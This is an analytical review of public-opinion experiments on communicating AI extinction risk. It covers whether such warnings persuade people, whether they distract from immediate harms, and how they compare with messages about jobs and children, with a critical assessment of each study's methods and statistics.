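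The same distinction applies to the experiment in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, led by Tabi Ward. Each of the 1,794 participants read a short story about an AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. All the stories raised concern, but those about a single victim raised it more than those that gave statistics. Ward's team concluded that the single-victim stories worked better because they were more vivid, but this relies on readers' own ratings of vividness. The most compelling story was about an imagined future victim of a nerve agent designed with AI, so the fact that extinction has no victims yet doesn't seem to rule out this approach.

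Some campaigners think it is a mistake to rely on fear of extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that people avoid reminders of their own mortality and so disengage from extinction narratives. Roniger's fear article made people slightly more willing to read and talk about AI risks, which is evidence against the strongest version of that argument. But survey participants have already agreed to read what they are given, so the result doesn't show whether people would skip a frightening headline in the news.

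### Longer articles and one-sentence warnings

Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen ran a larger randomised experiment in May 2024 and published it in *Science Communication* in 2025. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, and another read one of similar length on its risks.

The risk article was mostly about ordinary harms, such as surveillance, medical errors and students who never learn to write, so it is closer to a concrete-harm message than to an extinction warning. Its effect still gives some idea of how much a page of bad news about AI can change support for regulation.

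On scales from 1 to 7, the risk article lowered support for developing AI by 0.67 points and raised the importance people attached to federal regulation by 0.21. These changes are roughly 0.4 and 0.12 standard deviations, estimated from the reported significance levels and group sizes. The effect on regulation is about as large as the effect of a scientific-consensus message on people's own belief in the science. The benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points but did not reduce support for regulation.

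The risk article also moved readers 0.22 points away from the view that science overcomes problems and toward the view that it creates new ones, which matters to anyone who relies on scientists' authority.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. This may partly explain why the control group had 1,330 people and the other two had 829 and 877. It could also mean that the people left in the article groups were more patient readers than those in the control group. In addition, the paper gives identical figures, 0.67 and 0.24, for support for AI development and for whether its benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error.

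A one-sentence warning seems to have much less effect. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen describe an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021), who told some people that AI "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". Among those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who saw no such message. A study would need more than 4,000 people per group to reliably detect a difference of three percentage points. The warning also mentioned other dangers, and some participants saw pictures of frightening AIs from films, so even this difference may not be due to the idea of extinction.

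Even so, short texts can raise concern about catastrophe itself. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that headlines did this in University of Zurich experiments.

### News reports and videos about extinction

Real news reports and videos have produced larger changes, but in studies without a control group. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports the first of these studies, run by the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival. In December 2022, the Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, then read an article or watched a video and estimated it again.

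The average estimate rose by 6.8 percentage points, from 13.5% to 20.3%. That is about five times the increase in the AI Impacts poll, in which people read only a short argument. Videos raised estimates by 4.8 points more than articles did. A demand effect could explain some of the rise.

The Observatory also asked people to list three events that might cause human extinction. It counted an item as having raised a person's awareness if the person ranked AI higher afterwards or mentioned it for the first time. By this measure, the items raised the awareness of 26% to 64% of the people who saw them.

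The Observatory used a similar rule for the probability estimates, counting a fall as no change. That makes random changes look like success. Applied to the AI Impacts poll, the rule would count the 20% of people who raised their estimate and ignore the 15% who lowered it. The change in the average avoids this problem because it includes both groups.

In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on Americans, again with 50 people for each.

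| Item | Rise in average estimate (percentage points) | Rise in concern (0–10 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| CNN: Stuart Russell on why AI experiments must be paused | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on why AI needs a six-month pause | 9 | 1.3 |
| The Economist: how to stop AI going rogue | 8 | 1.5 |
| Time: Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 11 | 1.3 |
| Time: Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | 4 | 1.3 |
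| Fox News video: the White House responds to concerns about AI | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article: an AI pioneer on AI "possibly wiping out humanity" | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trust in the outlet matters. Over 80% of people who saw the CNN, CNBC, Economist and Time items had some trust in the source, compared with 55% to 62% for Fox News. But the items also differed in length, speaker and argument, and the Fox News video raised the average estimate about as much as the Economist item did. The Observatory also didn't separate items that quoted a probability from those that didn't, so the study can't isolate the effect of warnings without numbers.

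The same participants said whether AI laboratories should pause training systems more advanced than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium* reports that the share answering "yes" rose from 24% to 39%. The share saying the government should impose a pause if the laboratories didn't act rose from 22% to 35%.

These are large increases, but several of the items argued for a pause. Support for a laboratory pause was highest, at 54%, among people who had just watched Russell or Marcus argue for one. The Fox News article was closer to a plain extinction warning, and it raised people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause by only 0.1 on a 0-to-10 scale. The CNN interview and Yudkowsky's article each raised it by 1.5. Distrust of Fox News might explain part of that gap, but the results are better evidence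 that advocating a policy raises support for it than that a warning alone does.

With 50 people per item, a figure such as 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A commenter also warned that people on Prolific, the website the Observatory recruited from, are more liberal and educated than the public, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden. The Observatory replied that its samples were large enough to show big changes. That reasonably addresses the concern about size, but a larger sample from the same website would have the same political slant.

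### Does agreeing with a warning mean it was persuasive?

Most Americans agree with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement about extinction. Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 US adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of its publication, and adjusted the results to represent the adult population. An estimated 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support rather than agreement, 58% were in favour and 22% opposed.

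This agreement does not show that the sentence persuaded anyone. Rethink Priorities showed it to everybody and did not ask for their views beforehand, so those who agreed may already have held that opinion. Agreeing is also easy, because the sentence doesn't mention what the world would have to give up to make AI a priority. Rethink Priorities warned that agreement might not carry over to support for specific policies.

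People can also agree with the sentence without being very afraid of AI, because they can reasonably want governments to prevent a catastrophe they think is improbable. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) includes results from an earlier Rethink Priorities poll, in which only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% who picked nuclear war. In the same poll, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years.

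People can also reject the sentence without rejecting the risk. When Rethink Priorities asked people who disagreed with it why, 36% said other priorities were more important, often climate change. Only 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and some of them thought AI posed other risks. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war may have reduced support for the sentence among people who worry about AI but would not rank it so high.

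Everyday worry barely changed around the time of the statement. Rethink Priorities asked the same question about worry in April and June, and a randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time. This difference, about 0.07 standard deviations, could be due to chance. The comparison is also weak evidence about the statement's effect, because many people had probably not heard of it and other news about AI appeared in the same weeks.

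Before the talk began, agreement with a similar statement was already 34 points higher in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed. That gap probably reflects who chose to attend much more than it reflects persuasion.

To test the sentence properly, researchers would show it to a random half of their sample and then ask everyone about regulation. They could also show some people the list of signatories, to find out whether the warning or the names changed people's answers.

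### How much room is left for support to grow?

A ceiling effect is a problem for new studies, but it doesn't fully explain the small effects in older ones. In Rethink Priorities' first 2023 poll, 70% of US adults thought AI should be regulated. To raise this to 75%, a message would have had to persuade one in six of the remaining 30%. The same poll found 51% support for a pause, which left more room for an increase and may be one reason why Roniger's fear article stood out on that question.

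Support for regulation now has less room to rise, at least on broad questions. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that three-quarters of US adults want strong regulation. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Raising that figure by five points would require persuading more than a third of the remaining voters.

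Both organisations advocate AI regulation, and their choice of questions may have made support look higher than it is. But the academics Lundgren and Tallberg also found strong support for regulation in all seven countries they studied in December 2025.

Researchers can avoid much of the ceiling by making people choose between things they want. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The preference was weaker among elite respondents, defined as highly educated people with high incomes and managerial or professional jobs.

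Lundgren and Tallberg gave all respondents the same balanced account of AI's benefits and risks, so they did not test the effect of warnings. Respondents who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, but this is a correlation, like the link Bullock and colleagues found between perceived risk and support for slowing or banning AI. Showing an extinction warning to a random half of respondents before they chose would test whether raising perceived risk strengthens the preference for safety.

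We don't yet know how long the effects last. Roniger, the Observatory, and Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen all asked people for their views right after the warning. The Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If half of the 0.12 standard deviation effect in the *Science Communication* experiment persisted, a follow-up survey would need about 4,400 people per group to detect it reliably.

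Public awareness of AI extinction risk also appears to have risen since most of these studies. *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* (2026) reports the share of Americans who include AI when the Observatory asks them to list three possible causes of human extinction. It was 7% in December 2022, 15% in April 2024 and 34% in the latest survey. The Observatory calls this a rough measure, and each survey used a small online sample. If the trend is real, many people in a control group today have already heard the warning, so an experiment would measure the effect of hearing it again.

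## Do extinction warnings make people worry less about immediate harms?

Extinction warnings probably don't make people worry less about immediate harms, or at least not by much. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people and found that headlines about AI catastrophe made catastrophe seem more plausible but didn't consistently make bias, misinformation or job losses seem less plausible. In one experiment, readers thought the immediate harms would matter less, but the next experiment failed to reproduce this. The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction diverts news coverage, research money or lawmakers' time from those harms.

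### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, people and institutions can attend to only a few problems at once, so attention to extinction reduces attention to the harms that AI already causes. Extinction draws attention more easily because it is dramatic and famous people warn about it. Technology companies may also prefer to discuss it, since rules for hypothetical future systems cost them less than liability for the systems they sell now.

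Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that technology leaders market their products as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She called the result "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In a 2023 Scientific American article, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender had urged a focus on real harms over "end-of-humanity hype". The same year, a *Nature* editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

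Critics still argue that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms. Ball (2026) repeated this argument in September in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. Four days earlier, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that a constant focus on the end of the world had made things worse. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also said that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues.

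Nick Clegg made a version of the argument while he was president of global affairs at Meta, so it doesn't come only from critics of the industry. That is some evidence against the claim that extinction talk serves technology companies.

Extinction warnings could distract people from immediate harms even if the risk of extinction is real. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could still think it gets too much attention. But people who disagree about the size of the risk will also disagree about how much attention it deserves, and no experiment on distraction can resolve that disagreement.

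### Three experiments with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis on individuals. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found all participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

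Participants in each experiment saw either no headlines or five headlines, each with a short lead text, on one of three topics: existential threats from AI, its immediate dangers to society, or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in content rather than in tone or political slant.

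Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The main questions were about:

- **capability:** how likely it is that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the issue described
- **likelihood:** how likely the outcome is within the next ten years
- **impact:** how significant the outcome would be if it happened

In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked only about capability. They then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about those separately in the second experiment and asked all three questions in the third.

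In the third experiment, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated the immediate harms as more likely. This was true whichever headlines they had seen. They rated the two kinds of harm as about equal in impact.

Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate harms, but the ratings support only the narrower claim that people consider those harms more likely. AI already produces biased decisions and misinformation, so anyone should rate those as likelier than catastrophe within ten years, but could still consider catastrophe the more important problem. The equal impact ratings are also hard to interpret, because a person who rates job losses 9 out of 10 can rate the end of humanity only one point higher. The ratings also don't show which message persuades people better, which Trippenbach and colleagues examined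 in a message test for the Seismic Foundation.

The existential headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with seeing no headlines.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change in points | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P value |
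|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1–5) | February | +0.18 | +0.05 to +0.31, or narrower | below 0.005 |
| Capability (1–5) | June | +0.12 | +0.02 to +0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1–10) | June | +0.14 | −0.11 to +0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | May | +0.36 | +0.03 to +0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1–10) | June | +0.07 | −0.18 to +0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1–10) | May | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13, or narrower | 0.051 |
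| Impact (1–10) | June | +0.11 | −0.18 to +0.40 | 0.67 |

The intervals are calculated from the published estimates and their unadjusted P values. A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Together, an estimate and its P value give the standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. Each interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

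The adjusted P values account for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi preregistered across the three experiments. After the adjustment, only the February result is clearly significant, and it goes against the distraction hypothesis. People who read about catastrophe thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harm.

### How large a drop could the experiments have missed?

A study that finds no drop in concern is informative only if it could have detected one. The smallest effect a study can detect with 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors. For the June capability question, the standard error was about 0.05 points on the 1–5 scale, so the experiment could reliably detect a drop of about 0.14 points.

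If concern is strictly limited, the distraction hypothesis predicts that every point added to concern about existential harm comes off concern about immediate harms. The existential headlines added 0.25 points, so the rating of immediate harms should have dropped by 0.25, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected that. Instead the rating rose by 0.12, and the whole interval is above zero. The rise may be due to chance, given the adjusted P value, but a one-for-one trade is very hard to reconcile with this result.

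The 1–10 scales are less informative. The smallest drop that the June experiment could reliably detect was about 0.36 points for capability and likelihood, and about 0.41 for impact. The headlines raised existential capability by only 0.31 points, so the experiment could easily have missed an equally large drop in immediate capability. But the interval for immediate capability goes no lower than −0.11, which makes a drop of 0.31 implausible. A drop of 0.10, about a third as large, is still possible.

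The best evidence for distraction is the May result on impact. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than people who had read nothing, with an adjusted P value just above 5%. They also rated those harms as somewhat more likely. Both changes would make sense if people were comparing immediate harms with catastrophe. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may see a biased hiring system as less serious without thinking it any less common.

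The June experiment found no such drop. Weighting the two estimates equally gives an average drop of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so the true effect could be a small drop or no change.

However, if the true effect had been the same both times, a gap this large between the two results would appear only about 1% of the time. Nationality might explain the gap, since half of the May participants were British and all of the June participants were American. The questions might also matter. In May, each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas in June everyone rated all of them. The June control group therefore had to think about several existential risks too, which could have made immediate harms seem less serious to them as well and hidden the effect of the headlines. Comparing the Britons with the Americans in the May data, which Hoes and Gilardi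 have published, would test whether nationality matters.

### Questions about a harm draw attention to it

Surveys like these may also fail to detect distraction because they ask about every harm in turn. In a study described by CU Boulder (2020), the psychologist Leaf Van Boven and colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even momentarily, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing. If a participant forgot about biased algorithms while reading about extinction, the question about bias would remind them, but people don't get that reminder outside the survey.

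Ratings also let people avoid choosing between harms. A participant can give every harm a 9, while a voter with one question for a candidate has to pick a subject. Ranking is closer to that kind of choice, and Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank harms in the first two experiments, but they based their published conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

Distraction is also harder to detect because the control group saw no headlines. Reading five headlines about powerful AI could make every kind of harm seem more plausible, which could offset a loss of concern about immediate harms. Comparing the existential headlines with equally dramatic headlines about another use of AI would help separate the two effects.

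Hoes's description of the finding is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems.

### Worry can hold steady while attention falls

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change for years. The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis is that people have limited emotional resources, so when one threat worries them more, others worry them less. A rival hypothesis is that worry spreads from one threat to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* calls this affect generalization. Researchers could test both hypotheses during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suddenly gave almost everyone something new to worry about.

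Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as just as serious as before. Their average rating of its seriousness for "you and your family", the fourth measure, fell by only 0.10 on a five-point scale.

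Attention changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million tweets from the UK and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it began. Tweets about the virus enlarged the total too little to explain this fall. Only about 1.5% of tweets contained "covid", so adding them to an unchanged number of climate tweets would have lowered the share to about 0.143%.

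Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, found that as attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell but worry about it did not. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but the evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

Editors, funders and legislators respond partly to what people are talking about. If extinction dominated the conversation, immediate harms could get less attention and money even if people, when asked, were just as worried about them as before. This is the best argument against using the Hoes and Gilardi experiments to dismiss the distraction hypothesis.

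The comparison is limited because the pandemic was a far bigger shock than any news about AI. The pandemic and climate change are also separate subjects, whereas extinction and bias are both about AI, so a story about one may lead a reporter to the other. The findings on worry are also mixed. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people, cites studies in which worry about climate change did fall during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. Evensen and colleagues note that climate protests and wildfires in the months before the pandemic may have raised concern enough to offset a fall.

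### Has extinction crowded out other AI harms in public life?

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument about institutions. Critics claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies steer discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. From this they conclude that it distracts from harms that AI causes today.

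Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence that extinction warnings make people worry less about immediate harms. They think the success of ChatGPT explains both the fear of extinction and the growth in funding for generative AI, which rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, where companies usually played risks down. Politicians have continued to act on present harms. For example, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

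The veto is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bill takes up some of legislators' limited attention whether or not it becomes law. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, removing biased and toxic text from training data may do nothing to stop a system from escaping human control. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk.

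They also cite an analysis of what happened in 2023, after a public letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement had brought extinction into the news. It found several signs that attention to current harms had survived:

- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections.
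- **Funding.** In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. That was nearly four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.
- **Searches.** A statistical model of Google searches estimated how interest in extinction risk affected interest in 14 current-harm topics, advocates and organisations. For ten of them, the effect could not be distinguished from zero. The model estimated that interest in extinction risk reduced searches for copyright and "AI ethics" and increased searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League. Even so, people searched for copyright and AI ethics more after extinction risk gained attention than before.

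None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction debate. Interest in all aspects of AI was growing quickly after the release of ChatGPT. If funding for current harms doubled but would otherwise have tripled, the critics would be right even though the records show growth. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so money awarded in August may reflect priorities from before the debate took off. The search model assumes that, apart from general interest in AI, no unmeasured factor affected searches for both extinction and the other topics, and this assumption is unlikely to hold.

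At least one prominent proponent of the distraction argument, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, has abandoned it. When the Hoes and Gilardi paper came out, he said publicly that he had been wrong about distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought the fear had proved unfounded both for individuals' opinions and for advocacy groups' influence on policy. His example was Biden's executive order, which he thought had benefited both campaigners on extinction and campaigners on current harms.

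Extinction has been a minor topic in news coverage of AI's harms. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.2% of them. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal and rights-related risks, such as privacy violations and discrimination, in 32.9%.

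These figures make it hard to argue that extinction had taken over the news by late 2024. They are rough, because Allaham and colleagues used an AI model to sort the articles and it often chose a different category from the human coders. They also count a front-page story and a passing mention equally. Because they are averages for the whole period, they can't show whether coverage of discrimination dipped in the weeks when extinction was in the headlines, as the distraction hypothesis predicts.

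Critics have a better case on international governance. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that there is a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones that some of the most influential governance initiatives focus on. At the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness.

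The summit's organisers said that existing international and national processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes get enough time and money. Without the fear of catastrophe, there might also have been no summit, and so no roundtable on human rights.

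## Do messages about jobs, children and other concrete harms work better?

People usually find messages about jobs and children more compelling than extinction warnings, and in one British trial the extinction message did the least to make people willing to act. The evidence that messages about concrete harms win more support for regulating AI is much weaker. In one large experiment, political arguments about AI's economic effects changed which policies people favoured but made them less likely to engage with petitions.

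### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The best-known result comes from Trippenbach and colleagues, who surveyed 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes, to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They recruited people through online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election.

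| Theme | Overall result | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average score | Strongest among people over 65 |
| Children | Second, with the most consistent scores across its three messages | Stronger among women and people over 65 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Strongest among Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Picked as least persuasive more often than most themes | Strongest among people aged 25 to 34 |
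| Mental health | Low, largely because of one message | Strongest among people aged 35 to 44 |
| Existential risk | Lowest average score | Last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24 |

The results in the middle of the table don't fit well with Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that messages about tangible harms work better than messages about abstract ones. Inequality and mental health problems are happening now, yet those themes did worse than weapons of mass destruction, which most Americans know only from the news and films. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that current worries about global security raised the scores for weapons. If so, a message may benefit as much from being about something in the news as from being concrete.

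Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message can also pull down a theme's average. A mental health message began "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt" and went on to question what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. A better-written extinction warning might also have scored higher, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than how a message presented it.

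They discuss several ways of presenting a theme, including stressing the risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story, but not quoting a probability. Their results therefore can't show whether a message with a numeric estimate works better or worse than a warning without one.

### How MaxDiff turns choices into scores

Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,540 times in all.

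The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

A message scores +1 if people always pick it as the most compelling and −1 if they always pick it as the least compelling. The table uses invented numbers for four messages that appear together 100 times.

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
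|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Bias | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| Extinction | 8 | 45 | −0.37 |

The two choices in each question show how a person ranks most pairs of messages. Someone who picks the jobs message as most compelling and the extinction message as least compelling ranks jobs above the other three, and ranks children and bias above extinction. That gives five of the six possible comparisons, all except children against bias. Fifteen questions give 75 comparisons per person, or about 80,000 across the whole sample.

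MaxDiff can therefore rank messages far more precisely than a survey experiment of the same size can measure their effects. If all 18 messages were equally compelling and every choice were independent, chance would rarely move a message's score by more than about 0.02. The real margin is wider because each person made many choices, but a theme that comes last in most groups probably doesn't rank there by chance.

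Unlike ordinary ratings, MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, but its scores are only relative. People pick one best and one worst message in every question, so the scores in the example must add up to zero. They would look the same whether all four messages had greatly increased support for regulation or none had changed anyone's mind.

### What the ranking leaves out

Trippenbach and colleagues had no control group and did not measure how the messages changed people's views, so their ranking does not show which messages, if any, persuade people. In the AI Impacts poll, respondents gave even the sham argument about music a high rating.

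There is good evidence that warnings about catastrophe can change people's views, even though people rank these warnings low. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no effect. To check that their experiment could detect a change, they gave another group three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms from AI. The 97 people in this group whose answers they kept changed their views substantially.

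Hou and colleagues randomly assigned people to the different texts, with neutral articles about AI as the control, which makes the result more convincing than a before-and-after comparison. But the alarming articles covered social harms as well as catastrophe, so either could have caused the change. The study also paid participants to read three articles and pass a comprehension test, which most campaigners can't do.

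Asking people whether a message changed their minds is a poor substitute for measuring the change. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave 100 people one of four texts about catastrophic AI risks. When asked how it had affected their concern, 79% said they were more concerned. In the AI Impacts poll, which measured the change, only 20% raised their estimate. The questions differ, but Wilson's answer options probably inflated the result, since three described an increase in concern and only one a decrease. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and relatives.

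The Seismic test is also limited as a guide for campaigners, because a petition or protest needs a committed minority and a MaxDiff score is an average over everybody. If 10% of people picked an extinction message as the most compelling every time they saw it, and the other 90% picked it as the least compelling half the time, its score would be 0.10 − 0.45, or −0.35, about as bad as the extinction score in the table. But if that 10% signed petitions and people who preferred the jobs message didn't, the extinction message would still collect more signatures.

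In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat from AI to political action. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility.

Two of the paper's authors work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations. These organisations plan or advise on efforts to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in showing that a new campaign strategy works. But the paper treats extinction risk as a serious concern and is written for readers who share it, so its authors had no obvious reason to want extinction messages to fail.

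### Why might people resist extinction messages?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological explanations from research on other subjects. They did not test these explanations, and they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the explanations apply to reactions to AI.

**Avoiding thoughts of death.** The results fit poorly with terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, so they defend their existing view of the world and dismiss the message. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they did moderately well. Messages about children did even better, although focus group participants repeatedly brought up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. People may avoid thinking about their own deaths more than other people's, but that wouldn't explain why they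 found weapons more compelling than extinction, since either could kill them.

**Poor intuition for exponential growth.** Something that doubles every year will be 1,024 times as large after ten years. A person who assumes it will grow by the first year's amount every year will expect it to be only 11 times as large. Someone who thinks about AI this way may find a story about rapid self-improvement unrealistic.

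This bias could explain why people doubt a detailed scenario, but it explains less well why they would reject an expert's probability, because the expert has already made the forecast and the listener only has to decide whether to believe it. If the bias were the main obstacle, quoting an extinction estimate might be a good way to avoid it.

People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one. But people can remember a message without being persuaded by it, and they can worry about a danger that doesn't seem personal. In a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, 43% of participants were more concerned about AI's effects on society than on their own lives, and only 2.4% were more concerned about their own lives.

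Two experiments on other subjects tested the effects of making a distant risk feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helped people write stories about their own lives after a cut in science funding or a cyberattack on satellites. Other participants either read an expert-written story on the same subject or used the system to write about something unrelated.

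Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer by nearly the same amount in both experiments, but its effect on policy support varied widely.

| Subject | Compared with | Felt closer by | Policy support rose by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding (1,007 people) | Expert-written story | 0.36 standard deviations | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10, not significant |
| Satellite attack (894 people) | Expert-written story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
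| Satellite attack | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a larger effect on support in the satellite experiment because the subject is less polarising. They also measured support differently in the two experiments, which could explain part of the gap. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject became more supportive, while the effect on everyone else was close to zero.

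If messages about AI work the same way, making them personal should help most with dangers that people have heard little about, and less with familiar subjects on which they have already taken a side. The nerve-agent story in Ward's experiment suggests that a personal message can still be about a catastrophe.

A simpler explanation than any of these three is that many people may rank extinction last because they don't think it will happen. Hoes and Gilardi found that people consider immediate harms more likely than extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely doesn't need a psychological defence against it. Campaigners could respond to disbelief with evidence, but they might be unable to argue people out of a defence against thoughts of death.

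### The ranking depends on the question

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking asked 403 Americans how concerned they were about each of 16 possible problems with AI (Travis M., *Study Report*). Misinformation worried them most, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence ranked 13th, although the average respondent was still more than "somewhat concerned" about it.

This supports the Seismic finding about extinction, since the two studies took place in the same month and used different methods. It gives less support to the idea that everyday harms always come first, because participants were more concerned about autonomous weapons and ceding control to AI than about discrimination or inequality. Relationships with AI companions ranked 15th, but the list had no item on children, and children's involvement may be what makes such relationships alarming.

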